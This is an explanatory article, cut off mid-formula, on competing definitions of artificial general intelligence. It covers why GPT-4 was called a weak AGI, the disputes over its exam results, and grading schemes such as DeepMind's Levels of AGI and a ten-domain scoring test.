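# What counts as artificial general intelligence: GPT-4 as a weak AGI and the competing thresholds for the full one

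## What does "artificial general intelligence" mean, and what must a definition fix?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at some stated human level. Its opposite is narrow AI, which does one kind of task. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* gives translation, protein structure prediction and game playing as examples. A system can excel at any of these without being able to apply what it has learned to anything else. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, could only play chess.

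Most definitions of AGI agree up to this point. They differ over which tasks count and how high the human level is, so they set different thresholds for calling a system AGI. In September 2026, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, but that AI systems still lack essential faculties by others. A weak AGI attempts a wide range of tasks but falls well short of skilled people in depth, memory, reliability or autonomy. A full AGI meets some more demanding definition, which the speaker has to name.

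The usual candidate for a weak AGI is GPT-4, a large language model that OpenAI released in March 2023. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Training runs enormous quantities of text through the model and automatically adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions of the next word. The finished model writes an answer by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word and adding it to the text. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions.

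Predicting the next word is as specific a training task as playing chess, but texts cover almost every subject, and predicting the next word of a legal judgment or a chemistry exercise takes some knowledge of law or chemistry. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser interviewed, therefore considers language a special task that, once mastered, lets users ask a model for an open-ended range of things.

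### Where the term came from

In 1997, Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland defined "advanced artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper on how molecular manufacturing and AI might destabilise relations between armed states. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in nearly any industrial or military operation that otherwise needs a human mind, such as running a mine, piloting an airplane or planning a battle. His criterion was whether the system could replace a person at the work, and he did not require it to be conscious.

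The term spread independently of Gubrud's paper. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and wanted a less controversial title than "Real AI". Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2005. Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after he had begun to use the term. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* puts the coinage in the mid-20th century but cites no document. The phrase is probably more recent, though the ambition certainly dates from then.

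Goertzel could have used "strong AI", the futurist Ray Kurzweil's term at the time for much the same idea. He disliked it because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed insulting to people who had built very good chess programs, and because the philosopher John Searle had already used "strong AI" for a claim about whether machines have minds. (The "weak" in "weak AGI" is unrelated to Searle's claim.) Goertzel also had doubts about the word "general", since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

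The new name also implied a criticism of the field. In Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explained that the term appealed to researchers who thought their field had become too absorbed in single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, took it as a slight on everyone else and pointed out that many of the "narrow" projects later helped advance the whole field.

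### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg then tried to define intelligence precisely. After surveying some 70 informal definitions, Legg and Hutter (2007) settled on one sentence in *Universal Intelligence*: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

An agent here is anything that receives signals and responds with actions, and an environment is whatever it acts on. The agent's goal is expressed as a reward, a number that the environment returns after each action. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the winnings are the reward. A player who notices that the coins are biased and adjusts the guess earns more. Nearly any game, puzzle or test fits this form.

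The formula adds up the agent's success over all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

π is the agent and Υ is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments μ that follow computable rules and whose rewards add up to no more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in a given environment, so it lies between 0 and 1. K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Universal intelligence is the sum of the agent's expected rewards across all environments, each multiplied by a weight that halves with every extra bit of complexity. An environment with a 10-bit description has a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit description has a weight of about one in a million. The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits, and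 gives higher scores to agents that follow it.

Deep Blue scores very low on Legg and Hutter's measure, because chess is one environment with a small weight and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others. They rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of its observations, actions and the rewards that followed, because that program gains a little reward in a great many environments.

The formula gives each agent a real number, Υ. Agents that act at random score near the bottom, and AIXI, a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the highest expected future reward, scores at the top. Nothing in the formula refers to people, and no value of Υ marks the start of general intelligence. The scale also has no gap where a line would naturally fall. Given any two agents, one can build a third that tosses a weighted coin at the start and then behaves like one or the other. Its expected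 reward in every environment is the weighted average of theirs, and so is its Υ. Changing the weight of the coin can produce any value between their two scores.

Nobody knows what a human would score on this measure, so the human score cannot yet serve as the threshold. Legg and Hutter expected a person to do well in very simple environments but could not tell about complex ones, because much of the brain specialises in handling signals from human senses. No program can calculate K in every case, which is why *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) treats the measure as a theoretical definition that cannot directly evaluate real systems. K also depends on the reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions, and a different choice can reverse the order of two agents. The measure gives a clear sense to "more general" and "less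 general", but it cannot be used to determine whether GPT-4 is an AGI.

### The choices behind a threshold

Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, an essay from early 2026, separates two continuous scales: how many tasks a system can do, and how well it does each. A pocket calculator is far beyond any person on the second scale and almost at zero on the first. Todd regards the human level as the natural place for a line, and most definitions put it there. But "the human level" is not yet a threshold. Someone who wants to apply it must also decide:

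- which tasks count, and whether physical work is among them
- what share of those tasks the system must manage
- which people are the comparator, the group against whom the system is measured
- what level it must reach, and how reliably
- how much time and money it may use, and which tools
- how much prior training it may have had
- how much of the work it must do without human help.

Published definitions settle some of these points and leave others open. OpenAI's charter refers to "most economically valuable work". *Levels of AGI*, a grading scheme that researchers at Google DeepMind proposed in 2023, covers a wide range of non-physical tasks. As Scientific American noted, it does not list those tasks or specify how many separate a general system from a narrow one. The AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton requires "nearly all" of the cognitive things that people do. "Most" could mean 51 tasks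 in 100, and "nearly all" could mean 95. A definition also needs a rule for weighting the tasks. Writing a limerick counts as much as planning a hospital's budget if all tasks have equal weight, but it counts for very little if they are weighted by the wages people earn from them.

The required share of tasks matters largely because AI systems improve unevenly. They exceed people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. If a system instead matched people on every task at once, it would meet the "most" and "nearly all" thresholds on the same day. In early 2025 Science News gave the example of models that answered doctoral-level science questions but miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A common explanation is that language models receive text in chunks of several letters, so the spelling is partly hidden from them. Because abilities are so uneven, a small change in the task list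 or the required share can shift the date at which a system counts as AGI by years.

Researchers estimate a system's abilities with benchmarks, which, like student exams, are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark can only sample the tasks that a definition covers, and tasks with one right answer are the easiest to mark. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, complained to Science News that many developers publish a single accuracy figure for each benchmark, which hides what readers need to see, how unevenly the system performs. An examiner can assume that a person who passes an exam such as the bar has many abilities it does not test, but Mitchell objects that nobody can assume this of a machine with the same score.

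Todd has little interest in machines that beat randomly chosen adults, because employers hire specialists. Comparing the system with specialists is reasonable for a definition about work, but it sets an odd standard that no single human would meet, since the system is compared with a tax adviser in one field and a translator in the next. A definition must also set the level of performance required, which could be that of the median specialist, the top tenth or the best alive.

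Reliability is easy to overlook because a success rate looks like a level of skill. Suppose a system does a task correctly 70% of the time. A job that requires getting five such tasks right will succeed only about 17% of the time if the errors are independent.

The budget a system is allowed can change the verdict just as much. On ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, OpenAI's model o3 cost about $30 a puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one, according to figures from the benchmark's creator, François Chollet, in Science News. Legg and Hutter argue that resources have no place in the definition of intelligence, because a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person merely because its brain was smaller. Their argument is sound for intelligence as a property of a system, but it carries less weight where AGI means something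 that can take over people's jobs, because no employer would pay $3,000 for an answer that a clerk supplies for $30. A definition must also fix the resources given to the people in the comparison. A reader of Todd's essay objected that a mathematician with algebra software is a much stronger opponent than one with pencil and paper.

A harness is the software around a model that supplies its tools, memory and prompts. A language model may well go wrong if it has to multiply two ten-digit numbers by predicting the digits, but it gets the answer right in a harness with a calculator. A test score therefore measures the model and the harness together. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes one attempt to deal with this, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, whose developers run different systems in one common harness. Some people argue that current models already have the raw ability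 for AGI and only lack the right harness. Todd replies that some of the gaps look like gaps in ability, and that a harness nobody has built yet cannot count in any case.

People who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about how much its prior training should matter. Joscha Bach, one of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to train on the entire internet. Chollet goes further and defines intelligence by how efficiently a learner acquires new skills. Legg and Hutter had raised the same problem by asking whether a young child, who learns quickly but can do very little, is as intelligent as an adult. A definition based only on present performance favours the adult, as well as a language model that has read more than any adult could.

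Lassiter and Bent's survey defines autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. Autonomy matters because a person can do much of the work unnoticed. If an analyst divides a report into twelve steps, checks each one and decides when the report is finished, the system has done less than one that wrote the report from a single line of instructions.

The idea of general intelligence in machines once clearly included physical work. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. A later proposal, the "coffee test", requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. According to Mitchell, definitions dropped physical work when it became clear that machines would go on struggling to handle objects. The change came from slow progress in robotics rather than a new insight into intelligence. It matters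 most for definitions based on work, because much paid work is physical.

### A worked example

Suppose a system drafts commercial contracts, and the lawyers who review them find 70 of every 100 fit to sign. All the figures here are invented. The definition changes one choice at a time, while the system and its drafts stay the same.

| Choice | The system passes if | The system fails if |
|---|---|---|
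| Comparator | the comparator is adults without legal training, who get 5 drafts in 100 right | the comparator is commercial lawyers, who get 90 in 100 right |
| Reliability | more than half of the drafts must be fit to sign | 95% of the drafts must be fit to sign |
| Budget | only the system's running costs count | the whole cost of a signed contract counts |

In the budget row, whether the system passes can depend on the cost of checking its drafts. A lawyer charges $1,000 for a finished contract, corrections included, so 100 contracts cost $100,000. The system produces 100 drafts for $1,000, but someone has to find the 30 bad ones. If a careful check costs $700 a draft, checking adds $70,000, and having a lawyer rewrite the 30 failures adds another $30,000. The total is $101,000, slightly more than the lawyer's price. If the firm can check a draft for $200, the total falls to $51,000 and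 the system passes, although its drafts are no better.

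## Why was GPT-4 called a weak AGI?

Some people called GPT-4 a weak AGI because of its breadth. It could draft a legal memo, work through a chemistry exercise and write computer code without OpenAI training a separate version for each task. Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, called it "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" in a note on his website.

Matuschak thought that GPT-4 almost always does at least as well as a typical well-educated teenager on short intellectual tasks, and often much better. To him this obviously made it some kind of AGI, with several qualifications. He knew his standard was mild. The forecasting site Metaculus sets stricter conditions for "weakly general AI", and he thought GPT-4 had almost met them.

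Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. GPT-4 is one system, and nobody trained it separately for each task.
2. It attempts almost any task that fits into a short text.
3. On many of these tasks it does as well as an educated person.
4. A system with these three properties is general, as Deep Blue was not.
5. GPT-4's faults concern how well, how fast and for how long it can work, so they make it weak but not narrow.

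Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig give the fullest version of this argument in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay published in Noema Magazine in October 2023. Norvig is a computer scientist at Stanford who used to direct research at Google. They discuss the leading language models of the time as a group and do not call them weak, though they admit that the models invent citations and make simple arithmetic mistakes. They argue that the models are general in five ways: they cover any topic that people have written about online, do many kinds of task, handle images and sometimes sound as well as text, converse in dozens of languages, and can take up a new task from a description or a few examples in the prompt, without further training.

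This last ability, called in-context learning, is the most important to the argument. Engineers who built a narrow system had to choose its tasks beforehand and collect labelled examples for each one, and the system could do only those tasks, however many there were. Users can give a language model any task they can describe. One of the essay's examples is a request for "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters, such as "push" and "pull".

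Agüera y Arcas and Norvig claim that these models crossed a threshold, but also that general intelligence is continuous. Both can be true if the threshold is about which tasks a system will take on and the continuous scale is about how well it does them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the models with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. Today's machines far exceed its speed, memory and reliability, but people still recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its operators could program it with loops and conditions.

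The comparison is a little too favorable to the models. ENIAC could in principle carry out any calculation that a modern computer can, given enough time and storage, so its faults were matters of degree. A language model may accept a task and still be unable to do it, however long it runs. Step 3 of the argument therefore needs evidence, which in 2023 came mostly from exams.

### The exam results

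OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 with its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on exams written for people. OpenAI used recent past papers or commercial practice papers and did no training specifically for these exams. In the multiple-choice sections, the prompt included worked answers from a similar exam. Experienced graders marked the formal essays. The table gives OpenAI's estimates in percentiles. A candidate at the 90th percentile does better than about 90% of test takers.

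| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (for US lawyers) | about 10th | about 90th |
| GRE Verbal (for graduate school) | about 63rd | about 99th |
| GRE Writing | about 54th | about 54th |
| SAT Math (for college admission) | about 70th | about 89th |
| US biology olympiad, semifinal | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
| AP Calculus BC (advanced high school) | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
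| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 10th–19th | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | below 5th | below 5th |

GPT-4 did as well as an educated person on many of these exams, but not on nearly all of them. It made no progress on the writing exams in the table and did badly in programming contests. On LeetCode, a site with coding exercises, it solved 31 of 41 easy problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones.

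The report also supports step 1. On a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4 answered 86.4% correctly, while the best earlier system, which its developers had tuned for that test, reached 75.2%. GPT-4 beat the best specially tuned systems on six of seven such benchmarks, although for one of the six OpenAI had mixed similar arithmetic problems into the training data. GPT-4 picked up nearly all of this ability by predicting text, before the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. It averaged 73.7% on the exams' multiple-choice questions before that later training and 74.0% after it.

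*GPT-4 passes most of the 297 written Polish Board Certification Examinations* (2024) reports a larger test of breadth, using exams for medical specialists that each have 120 questions and a pass mark of 60%. GPT-3.5 passed none, one version of GPT-4 passed 184, and a later version passed 222. The earlier version of GPT-4 failed every exam in eight specialties, most of them dental, so its ability was uneven even within medicine.

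### The dispute over the bar exam

GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile result on the bar exam drew the most attention, but the percentile depends heavily on which test-takers it is compared with. OpenAI gave no source for the figure, and the organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles. Daniel Martin Katz and colleagues, who ran the test for OpenAI, mentioned only a chart from a recent sitting. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the figure fits a chart for a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than candidates overall. Martínez kept GPT-4's reported score of 298 out of 400 and compared it with other groups of test-takers.

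| Comparator | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | about 95th | about 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The 45th percentile in the bottom row compares GPT-4 only with first-time candidates who pass. Martínez estimates that 31 of every 100 first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, including all 31 who fail. The other 31 are 45% of the 69 who pass. The abstract of his paper gives the 48th percentile, which corresponds to a score of 300 in his table. These figures are estimates, because Martínez assumed that scores follow a bell curve and calculated its width from New York's pass rate.

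The essays are closer to what lawyers do than the multiple-choice questions are, but GPT-4's essay score is less certain than its multiple-choice score. Katz and colleagues marked the essays by comparing them with sample answers from Maryland, without the official marking guide. They report no training in marking bar exams, and they initially knew which answers came from the model. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4's true essay score were nine points lower, its essays would fall below the 5th percentile of candidates who passed.

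When he repeated the multiple-choice test, GPT-4 averaged 75.6% correct over 50 runs, almost exactly the original figure. But the wording of the prompt made a considerable difference. Accuracy was 70.9% with a bare request to answer the question and 79.5% with sample questions and explanations. Those scores correspond to the 48th and 82nd percentiles among candidates who passed.

Katz and colleagues rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Both sides agree that GPT-4 passed the bar exam. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, and Martínez accepts that it would have failed only if the essay marks were wildly wrong. The argument for a weak AGI depends only on a pass, since someone who passes the bar in the lower half is still educated. Martínez's correction is more damaging to the stronger claim that GPT-4 had overtaken most lawyers.

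### Had GPT-4 seen the answers?

An exam result means less if the questions were in the training data, because a model may then reproduce an answer it could not have worked out. Researchers call this contamination. OpenAI checked for it by removing spaces and symbols from each question, picking three random strings of 50 characters and searching the training data for them. If any string appeared there, OpenAI discarded the question and recalculated the score. It reported the lower of the two scores and concluded that contamination had very little effect overall.

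The check finds copied questions but can miss reworded ones, as OpenAI acknowledges. Outsiders could not run a better one, because OpenAI did not disclose the training data. *Caveat Lector* (2024), a paper on language models in legal practice, objects that nobody can judge how significant the bar exam result is without that information. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same complaint in *Communications of the ACM* and added that nobody could explain GPT-4's successes or predict its failures without knowing what it was trained on.

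GPT-4 cannot have memorised the questions in an exam that did not exist when OpenAI trained it. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) used the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology that came out on 4 June 2023, almost three months after GPT-4's release. On the questions without images, GPT-4 earned 49 of 229 marks. If it had done equally well on the rest, it would have scored 77 of 360. A candidate needed about 70 marks to be in the top 20% and about 97 to be in the top 10%, so GPT-4 would have placed between the 80th and 90th percentiles. But it earned only about a fifth of the marks, and its high percentile mostly reflects how hard the exam was for everyone.

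Another objection, which applies even to a clean exam, is that skill at familiar kinds of question does not show general ability. GPT-4's training text covers a great deal of law, so Martínez likens it to someone taking the bar exam with books open, while people take it with books closed. He also notes that multiple-choice questions do not resemble legal work. *Caveat Lector* likewise argues that passing the bar once reveals little about how a model would handle a real client's problem, but it still calls the result impressive because parts of the exam require memos on complicated cases.

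Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agree that passing a law or medical exam does not make a model a qualified lawyer or doctor, and they share Mitchell's view that a machine's pass is weaker evidence than a person's. They answer that better tests can include concepts and tasks the model has never met, and that the objection no longer applies to a system that passes such a test. They reject any further requirement about how the system works internally, such as that it must manipulate symbols according to rules. If a system passes without such rules and critics still think it lacks intelligence, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig say the critics should improve the test.

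This is a fair answer to critics who object to neural networks in principle. But it is incomplete evidence of general ability, because the essay describes in-context learning without reporting how often the models succeed at new tasks. A model could accept a request for equiantonyms and still get the letters wrong, which would show breadth but not skill.

### "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence"

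In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (March 2023), Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research concluded that it was reasonable to view GPT-4 as an early but still incomplete version of an AGI. They based this on experiments with an early, text-only version of the model. They wrote new and unusual tasks, combined skills from different fields and judged the answers largely by eye. One task was to prove, in rhyming verse, that there are infinitely many prime numbers. The tasks ranged from simple drawings to complex programs, according to WIRED's *What's AGI, and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical?* (2023).

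"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" acknowledges that its method was subjective and informal. Striking answers can show that a system can do something, but not how often it succeeds, and readers do not know how representative the examples are. It is also hard to tell whether a task is new. The proof about prime numbers is more than two thousand years old and appears in many textbooks, so GPT-4 may only have had to turn a familiar proof into verse. That still combines two skills that no system had been specially built to combine, and it supports step 2 better than step 3.

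The paper also records failures in arithmetic and in tasks that require planning. Bubeck and colleagues linked these failures to the way the model produces an answer piece by piece, with no separate working memory in which to draft the whole, look ahead and revise. They suggested that a more complete AGI might need something beyond next-word prediction.

WIRED illustrated the difficulty by asking ChatGPT for ten six-letter words whose third letter is "k". Its list included "Skater" and "Market". When WIRED repeated the test several times with GPT-4, it sometimes got the whole list right, but it often then apologised and gave wrong answers to follow-up questions. Part of the cause may be the same as for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". A well-educated teenager could easily check such a list, so Matuschak's comparison has exceptions even on short tasks.

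### What "weak" can mean

"Weak" can describe three different shortcomings, and the evidence does not support them equally.

GPT-4 did poorly in programming contests and at some kinds of writing, but it passed the bar exam and most of the Polish medical exams. "Weak" therefore doesn't fit if it means that GPT-4 did many things, all at a low level. A person with the same results would seem very well read but oddly careless.

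"Weak" might instead mean that GPT-4 was skilled only at short tasks, which is closest to Matuschak's own reasoning. GPT-4's bar exam results offer some support for this. Candidates have less than two minutes for each of the 200 multiple-choice questions, but between half an hour and an hour and a half for each essay. Compared with people who passed, GPT-4 was at the 69th percentile on the multiple-choice questions and the 15th on the essays. Length may not be the only cause, since essays also test writing and judgement. But METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, later found a similar pattern using a different method. It estimated GPT-4's time horizon at about 3.5 minutes, meaning that GPT-4 completes tasks that take a skilled person that long about half the time.

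Finally, "weak" might mean that GPT-4 had skill but lacked memory and autonomy. OpenAI said the model did not learn from experience and had a limited context window, the amount of text it could take into account at once. Its knowledge mostly ended in September 2021. A user could teach it a new rule within a conversation, but it kept nothing once that text was gone, which is what Matuschak meant by "amnesiac." The exams measured skill much better than autonomy, because an examiner had already divided the work into questions and decided what counted as finished. According to WIRED, the Microsoft researchers acknowledged that GPT-4 could not do all human work and had no desires of its own.

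The evidence therefore best supports the view that GPT-4 had considerable but uneven skill at short tasks and no lasting memory. Whether such a system counts as AGI depends on step 5, which treats a lack of memory as a shortfall in strength rather than generality. Amnesia offers some support for this, since a person with a severe case can still converse, reason and solve problems, and nobody would call that person's intelligence narrow. But that person learned for years before losing the ability, and would struggle in any job that builds on last week's work. Someone who regards learning as the core of general intelligence will say that GPT-4 lacked the most important part of it, even though it passed many exams.

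### How the label has aged

The argument was never specific to GPT-4. The online post *2022 was the year AGI arrived (Just don't call it that)* dated AGI's arrival to before GPT-4's release. GPT-3.5 already attempted much the same range of text tasks without separate training, so it met the first two steps. GPT-4's gains were mostly at step 3, where it passed the bar exam that GPT-3.5 had clearly failed. Anyone who names GPT-4 as the first weak AGI is therefore also requiring a certain level of skill, even if the argument seems to be only about breadth.

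Critics rejected the claim as soon as Agüera y Arcas and Norvig made it. In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, Marcus (2023) compared their essay to Minsky's belief in the 1960s that researchers could solve computer vision in a summer. The podcast episode *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023) called the essay "a maze of hype and moving goalposts".

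Developers have since released far stronger systems, but the disagreement continues. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that four academics in San Diego have argued in a Nature comment that AGI has already arrived. Musser's article of September 2026 quotes researchers who think that systems still lack essential faculties. Rising scores should have greatly weakened any objection to GPT-4 based only on low scores, so many critics evidently want something that exams do not measure, such as efficient learning or the ability to act independently.

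People who accept the argument still consider GPT-4 a weak AGI despite later progress, just as ENIAC is still a computer even though faster ones followed. They can describe its successors as less weak. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023), which sets out the Google DeepMind grading scheme, accommodates both sides by grading the general language models of that time as "Emerging" and reserving higher grades for systems that match skilled adults.

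## How can "human level" be graded?

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind graded GPT-4's generation as "Emerging" on a scale of performance, meaning how well a system does a task compared with people. They wanted a way to discuss progress toward AGI as well as AGI itself. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* compares the scale to the levels of driving automation, which gave carmakers and regulators a shared vocabulary for partly self-driving cars.

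| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | does not apply | calculator software | people doing small paid jobs online |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | none |
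| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none |
| 5, Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | none |

From level 2 upwards, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, for example, the comparison includes only adults who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the levels much harder to reach than they may look. Suppose one adult in ten plays chess. A program as good as the median player beats half of the players and everyone who cannot play, which puts it at the 95th percentile of all adults. If only one adult in 1,000 has a skill, the median practitioner is at the 99.95th percentile.

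The scale's second axis is generality, which is either narrow or general. A general system earns a level only if it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple code. They graded the models Emerging overall because the models were still at that level on most other tasks, including mathematics and those requiring factual accuracy.

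Rival definitions of AGI fall at different points on this scale. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI is already here fits the Emerging level. Morris and colleagues match the threshold in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional, three levels higher. They think Competent is closest to most other definitions, including Legg's description of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived may therefore be using different thresholds.

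Morris and colleagues do not provide a benchmark and call their placement of systems approximate. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but probably below 100%, since people are generally intelligent despite failing at some tasks. They also leave open whether a system must pass certain tasks, such as learning new skills, to count as general. That question matters for GPT-4 because it lacks lasting memory.

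### Degrees of generality

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, object that generality is a matter of degree. Anyone who wants to forecast a system's effects, they argue, needs to know how general it is, and a choice between "narrow" and "general" is too crude for that. They propose a scale of their own:

- **G.0:** the system can do no task in any domain.
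- **G.1:** it masters one task, such as a single game.
- **G.2:** it masters a family of related tasks, such as board games.
- **G.3:** it works across several domains that need different abilities, such as language and logic.
- **G.4:** it works across the majority of human cognitive domains.
- **G.5:** it can do everything that people can do cognitively.

They place AlphaGo at G.1, Waymo's self-driving car at G.2, and both GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's considerably stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3. Their scale is also coarse, since G.3 covers everything from a few domains to just under half of them.

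The objection applies to Morris and colleagues' table more than to their definition. They define generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, and a range can have any width. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, by contrast, requires a system to "master" tasks without specifying how well it must perform them or compared with whom. Lassiter and Bent make the same distinction in their survey, describing the first scale as based on a minimum level of performance and the second on the number and variety of tasks.

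An evaluator can combine the two approaches by reporting the share of tasks on which a system reaches each level, which is more informative than a single grade. Suppose a hypothetical system matches the median skilled adult on 70% of tasks, the 90th percentile on 40% and the 99th on 15%. The system is a Competent AGI if "most tasks" means more than half, but still Emerging if it means 90%. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, it reaches G.4 if mastery means the median, but only G.3 if mastery means the 90th percentile.

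### Ten domains and one score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) supplies the list of abilities that Morris and colleagues left out. It defines AGI as AI that thinks with at least the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The list comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists built by giving people many tests and studying which scores rise and fall together. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and narrow ones such as induction at the bottom.

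Ten broad abilities each contribute up to 10 points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57.

| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
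| On-the-spot reasoning | solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | understanding and producing images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
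| Speed | doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each domain is divided into narrower abilities with their own points. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction 2, planning 1 and adaptation 1. The remaining 2 are for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people know or believe. In one deduction question, the system must use facts about who knows whom to work out which person fits two descriptions. In the planning example, it must plan a 14-day trip to three cities that fits the available flights and a meeting with a friend. In the adaptation test, it must sort cards by inferring an unstated rule from feedback on its answers. GPT-4 earned no points for any of these abilities. GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half for induction and none for adaptation.

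The memory storage tests require a system to recall something after a delay, such as the name of a person it met yesterday or an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Both models scored zero on every part. In memory retrieval, they earned 4 of the 6 points for fluency but none of the 4 for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements presented as fact.

Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks that anyone can give a system by hand, and testers can add the best evaluations available at the time. Because the test has no fixed questions, developers cannot easily train a model to pass it, but two careful testers may score the same system differently. The paper's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57% is a poor guide to the stronger systems of late 2026.

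GPT-4's total is low partly because it lacks vision and hearing. Together these are worth 20 points, and the parts of working memory that involve images or sound are worth another 8, so a text-only system cannot score above 72, however well it reasons.

The weights also affect the totals. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten domains equally to reward breadth. Within the domains, planning is worth 1 point, the same as recognising letters and words, while geometry is worth 2. Someone who considers memory essential could give the memory-storage domain 30 points and divide the other 70 equally among the remaining nine. GPT-5's score would then fall from 57 to 44, and GPT-4's from 27 to 21.

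### What the total hides

Adding up points lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. A system that is mediocre in all ten domains, scoring 6 in each, gets the same total of 60 as one that scores 10 in six domains and 0 in four. If memory storage is one of those four, the second system can't remember anything from the day before.

The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, separates the two systems. It is 6 for the first system and 0 for the second, whose single zero makes the whole product zero. This suits abilities that depend on each other, such as planning a long project and remembering what has already been done. But the geometric mean is too severe to use alone. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both get 0 because neither stores memories, so it shows none of GPT-5's progress. It can also jump after a small improvement, since a single point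 for memory storage would raise GPT-5's total only from 57 to 58 but its geometric mean from 0 to 4.9.

Both averages belong to a family with the formula

$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

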